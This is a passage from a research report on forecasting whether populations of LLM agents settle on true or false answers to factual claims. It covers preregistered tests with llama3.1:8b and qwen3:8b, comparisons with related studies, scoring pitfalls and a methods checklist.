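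The runs followed the protocol of El and colleagues, with 32 agents and eight rounds, except that Fukushima assigned the starting answers. Between 12.5 and 75 per cent of the agents, chosen at random, began with the true answer to one of four false climate claims. Each run used a new network. Every agent went through the other 31 in random order and accepted each as a source with probability e^(−αr), where r was the number of sources it already had, so it always accepted the first. Raising α from 0.2 to 1 cut the average number of sources per agent from about ten to just under four. Agents kept the same sources for all eight rounds.

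A run counted as true if at least 60 per cent of agents held the true answer at the end, and as false if at most 40 per cent did. The test used runs that started with at most 25 per cent true answers. The forecast would pass if the proportion of these runs that ended false fell below 20 per cent at roughly 6.1 to 6.7 messages.

Fukushima ran 1,414 populations, of which 1,008 tested this forecast and the rest served as further checks. The table gives the results.

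| Average messages read | Runs ending false, from at most 25% true | Runs ending true, from 75% true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 28% |
| 8 | 96% | 40% |
| 7 | 97% | 35% |
| 6.3 | 91% | 45% |
| 5.5 | 91% | 38% |
| 3.7 | 75% | 40% |

Fewer runs ended on the false answer when agents read fewer messages, as the theory predicts, but the share never fell close to 20 per cent. Even when three quarters of the agents started with the true answer, only 28 to 45 per cent of runs ended on it. Fewer than half the runs ended on the true answer at every starting share and number of messages.

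### Separating the two causes

The measured update rule could have been wrong, or it could have been right and eight rounds too few. To test the rule, Fukushima applied it to the messages that the agent had actually read before each of about 283,000 updates, and compared the resulting probability with the agent's answer. This replay checks one update at a time, so errors can't build up from round to round.

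The replay kept the message weights from the 17 original claims but gave each new claim its own field. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about three percentage points on average. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a true answer, 0 for a false one), was between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for always predicting the average rate. On nearly even inboxes, the average error was below two percentage points. The message weights therefore carried over to the new claims.

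The field averaged 0.94 on the original claims but only 0.16 to 0.55 on the four new ones. A difference of that size can move this model's only fixed point from mostly true to mostly false, as the earlier five-message calculation showed.

Fukushima then simulated eight rounds with the same networks and starting states as the real runs, once with the old field and once with each claim's own field. The table compares the proportion of runs that ended false, again for runs that started at most 25 per cent true.

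| Forecast or result | 6.3 messages | 3.7 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old field, large population, unlimited rounds | 0% | 0% |
| Old field, eight rounds | 67% | 0.1% |
| Each claim's own field, eight rounds | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Real runs | 91% | 75% |

Under the old field, a population at 6.3 messages is just past the fold, where the true share rises very slowly. Most populations would not have had time to leave the false side, so the test would have failed there even if the field had been right. In the simulations with the old field, false endings fell below 20 per cent only at about five messages. At 3.7 messages, eight rounds were enough, so the short run can't explain why 75 per cent of the real populations ended false, but the error in the field can.

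Longer runs would not have made the forecast correct. When each claim has its own field, three of the four have only one stable outcome, mostly false, at every number of messages tested, so there is no tipping point for that outcome to merge with. The fourth claim has two stable outcomes at most of the settings, with a tipping point near 0.7.

The network assumptions mattered much less. Replacing the actual networks with independent draws from the population changed the simulated final shares by about 0.04. When Fukushima redrew each agent's sources without changing how many it had, the true answer's win rate changed by at most nine percentage points.

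With the right fields, the simulated final shares typically differed from the real ones by 0.09. This error was partly systematic. In 11 of the 12 conditions that started with at least 62.5 per cent true answers, the real populations ended 5 to 17 percentage points more accurate than the simulation. True-side messages gained a little influence with each round, perhaps because agents wrote better ones as the discussion went on. Fukushima tested this explanation by showing single agents messages from the runs and from the original stock, and found no clear difference. But agents gave the true answer every time they read true-side messages of either kind, so the test could not have detected an improvement.

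### A forecast that passed for the wrong reason

The August plan also included a test of whether message weights shrink as the inbox grows. Fukushima ran 300 populations with the prompt that states the agent's current answer, at averages of about five, four and three messages. The mostly false outcome should already have vanished at all three averages with constant weights and the old field, but should have remained with shrinking weights. At least 97 per cent of the populations that started mostly false ended false, as expected with shrinking weights.

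The pass was weak evidence. Once Fukushima used each claim's own field, both versions of the rule predicted mostly false outcomes. The final true shares still favour shrinking weights, because the real populations ended at 0.06 to 0.10, closer to the 0.10 to 0.20 predicted with shrinking weights than to the 0.25 to 0.39 predicted with constant weights. On one claim, the populations ended false although both versions had predicted true. A forecast can evidently get the outcome right with the wrong field if the error is in a direction that doesn't change the predicted outcome.

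### Tipping points in a second model

Fukushima repeated the procedure with qwen3:8b, this time measuring the field on each claim that the populations would discuss, which took 336 single-agent queries per claim. In an initial set of 480 runs on four claims, the forecasts had the right number of stable outcomes in all twelve conditions, although in one condition the match held only to within the spacing of the starting shares.

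Fukushima chose eight of 20 further claims for a larger test, using a rule fixed in advance that required at least four of the eight to have a predicted tipping point. Each chosen claim had 16 runs at an average of about eight messages and 16 at about 5.5, with starting shares from 6 to 94 per cent. The table gives the tipping points for the six claims that had any. The forecast for the other two was a single, mostly true outcome, and all their runs ended true.

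| Claim | Predicted, 8 messages | Observed, 8 messages | Predicted, 5.5 messages | Observed, 5.5 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| E | 0.09 | none | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The forecasts from single-agent measurements gave the right number of stable outcomes in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception was claim E at eight messages, where the predicted tipping point of 0.09 was just above the lowest starting share. Across the 11 observed tipping points, the forecasts had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for assuming that the initial majority always wins, which puts every tipping point at 0.5.

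All 11 predictions also lay within the 95 per cent intervals for the observed values, but this was not a very demanding test, because with 16 runs per condition most of those intervals were 0.15 to 0.2 wide. The 11 values come from only six claims. None of the 20 candidates was forecast to have a single, mostly false outcome, so this set could not test the kind of forecast that matters most to someone worried about false consensus.

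The data never showed the fold, the point at which the mostly false outcome vanishes. The closest evidence came from one of the first four claims, the negated claim that building solar and wind facilities does not use more energy than they produce. Of the ten populations that started at 12.5 per cent true at each setting, none ended true with eight messages and all ended true with 5.5. According to the map, the fold lies between these two settings. But no population on that claim started below 12.5 per cent, so a lower tipping point may still have existed. Observing the fold would require starting populations almost entirely false at each number of messages and running them long enough to settle.

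### Which forecasts came first

The next table separates what Fukushima fixed before the relevant runs from what came later.

| Forecast or rule | Fixed before the runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:8b loses its mostly false outcome below 6.4 messages | Yes | Failed |
| Test of shrinking against constant weights | Yes | Shrinking weights passed, on weak evidence |
| Predictions for reversing a claim's wording | Yes | The outcome followed the wording |
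| Rule for choosing the eight claims for qwen3:8b | Yes | Not a forecast |
| llama3.1:8b outcomes with each claim's own field | No | Final shares typically off by 0.09 |
| Final tipping points for qwen3:8b | No | Average error of 0.04 |

The dates are recorded in hashed files in Fukushima's own repository, not in a public registry. The forecasts in the last two rows are the most accurate. They were fitted using only single-agent data, not the populations' outcomes. For qwen3:8b, Fukushima had collected those data before running the populations, and had calculated an earlier version of the eight-claim forecasts to choose the claims. The final version changed the predicted number of outcomes in only one of the 16 conditions. Even so, someone who already knows the outcomes can unintentionally choose an estimation method that matches them. A repeat with new claims and the final method written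 down first would be stronger evidence.

### Forecasting from a population's own early data

Jain and colleagues tested their rate equations on populations that were already running. One hundred copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered five factual questions, such as who invented printing with movable type. Of these agents, 20 per cent had a document supporting the correct answer, 30 per cent had a misleading document, and 50 per cent had an irrelevant one. The agents updated one at a time and could also answer "I don't know".

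Jain and colleagues estimated the switching probabilities from the first 150 interactions, an average of one and a half per agent, and used them to predict the share of truthful agents over time. Across ten runs, the predicted and observed curves had an average correlation of 0.93. A version that calculated the probabilities from a logistic rule had a correlation of 0.90.

This test is easier than Fukushima's, which forecast where a population would go before any interactions had taken place. Here the estimates come from the first 150 interactions, which have the same agents, question, prompt, documents and network as the rest of the run, so the estimates already include the field that Fukushima's forecast got wrong. Those interactions also show which way the population is moving, and the equations only have to extrapolate from there.

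Correlation is also lenient because it ignores any constant error. Jain and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed one and is zero for a perfect match. It averaged about 0.04 for both versions. That corresponds to an error of about 14 percentage points, assuming natural logarithms and two answers near an even split.

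In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tests how well early data can forecast later opinions without a model of influence. Populations of 16 or 64 agents judged 24 opinion statements, and Itkin used the first three rounds to forecast the next three. A two-state baseline ignored who heard whom. It used only the chance that an agent who agreed would still agree in the next round and the chance that one who disagreed would switch, both estimated from the first three rounds. Itkin compared this baseline with a logistic rule that included each agent's neighbours. He had fitted that rule to other statements and adjusted only its intercept, which acts as the field, to the first three rounds.

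For populations running a Qwen model, the baseline's forecast of the share of agents who agreed was typically off by about 6 percentage points, and the logistic rule's by about 19. With a Gemma model, neither was clearly better. The comparison puts the logistic rule at a disadvantage, since most of its coefficients came from other statements. But it shows that a close match after a few observed rounds is little evidence that a forecasting model has captured how agents influence one another.

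Forecasts from early data are still useful for monitoring a population that is already running. They are less useful for deciding whether to run it, and they can mislead near a fold.

### Scoring individuals and scoring populations

A rule that predicts single updates well may still forecast the population badly, because each round of the forecast starts from the rule's own earlier predictions. Itkin compared single-update and population accuracy on 9,455 of the communities that El and colleagues had recorded. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours to a rule improved single-update predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test set. On new questions, it also reduced the average error in the population forecast, but only by about 1.6 percentage points. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved single-update predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not clearly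 improve population forecasts.

For Llama communities discussing political statements on networks of an unfamiliar type, adding neighbours made single updates easier to predict but raised the error in the population's average opinion from 21 to 27 percentage points. A rule with no influence between agents had an error of 9 points. Itkin picked out this combination after seeing the results, so it shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions but is not evidence that this is common.

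The scoring formula can also give the wrong forecast a better score when a population has two possible outcomes. Suppose it ends all true in 90 per cent of runs and all false in the rest. The correct average share is 0.9, which has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while an overconfident forecast of 1.0 has an expected absolute error of only 0.10. With squared errors, the correct average does better, at 0.09 against 0.10. It is better to predict the whole distribution of final shares and use a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

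### A checklist

The single-agent queries have to match the population in the number of messages as well as the claim. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, agents decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. Forecasts that used the response measured separately for each number of followed accounts closely matched the results from populations of 1,000 agents. Forecasts that averaged the response over those numbers failed badly on networks with hubs. They implied that a handful of initial sharers would be enough for a post to reach half the population, but it took 6 to 15 per cent of the agents.

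Group size matters in a similar way if each agent reads all the others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports that, across lists of 20 to 500 agents, the bias tended to shrink as the list grew, while the majority's pull stayed about the same or increased. A field measured with 20 agents could therefore be too strong for a population of 500.

When a forecast fails, the first check should be to replay the real inboxes through the measured rule. If the replay is wrong, the rule does not fit these agents. If the replay is right but a simulation on the actual networks is wrong, small errors may be building up, or the agents may be responding to something the rule leaves out, such as memory. If the simulation is right and only the fixed point is wrong, the likely causes are too few rounds, too small a population, or messages that are not independent.

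| Check | What to do | Sign of failure in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim and prompt | Measure the field on the claim the population will discuss, using its full prompt | Replayed updates err in the same direction for every mix of messages, and changing the field alone removes the error |
| Same number of messages | Query single agents with inboxes of every size that will occur | The replay error grows or changes direction with the size of the inbox |
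| Assigned starts | Choose at random which agents begin with the true answer, and repeat each claim from several shares, including some near 0 and 1 | The starting share predicts the outcome across all questions but not among runs on the same question |
| Matching horizon | Simulate the same number of rounds and apply the same pass mark to the simulation | Shares are still moving in the last round, and the simulation fails the pass mark along with the real runs |
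| Redrawn networks | Build a new network for each run, and repeat some starts on the same network | Runs on one network resemble one another more than they resemble runs on other networks |
| Enough runs | Repeat each condition and forecast the proportion of each outcome | Identical starts end on opposite sides, which suggests a start near a tipping point |
| Simple baseline | Score the forecast against no change, a win for the initial majority, and two switching rates without influence, giving each the same early data | The forecast does no better than the best of these |
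| Criteria fixed in advance | Write down the forecast, the pass mark and the estimation method before the runs | Whether the forecast passes depends on a choice made after seeing the results |
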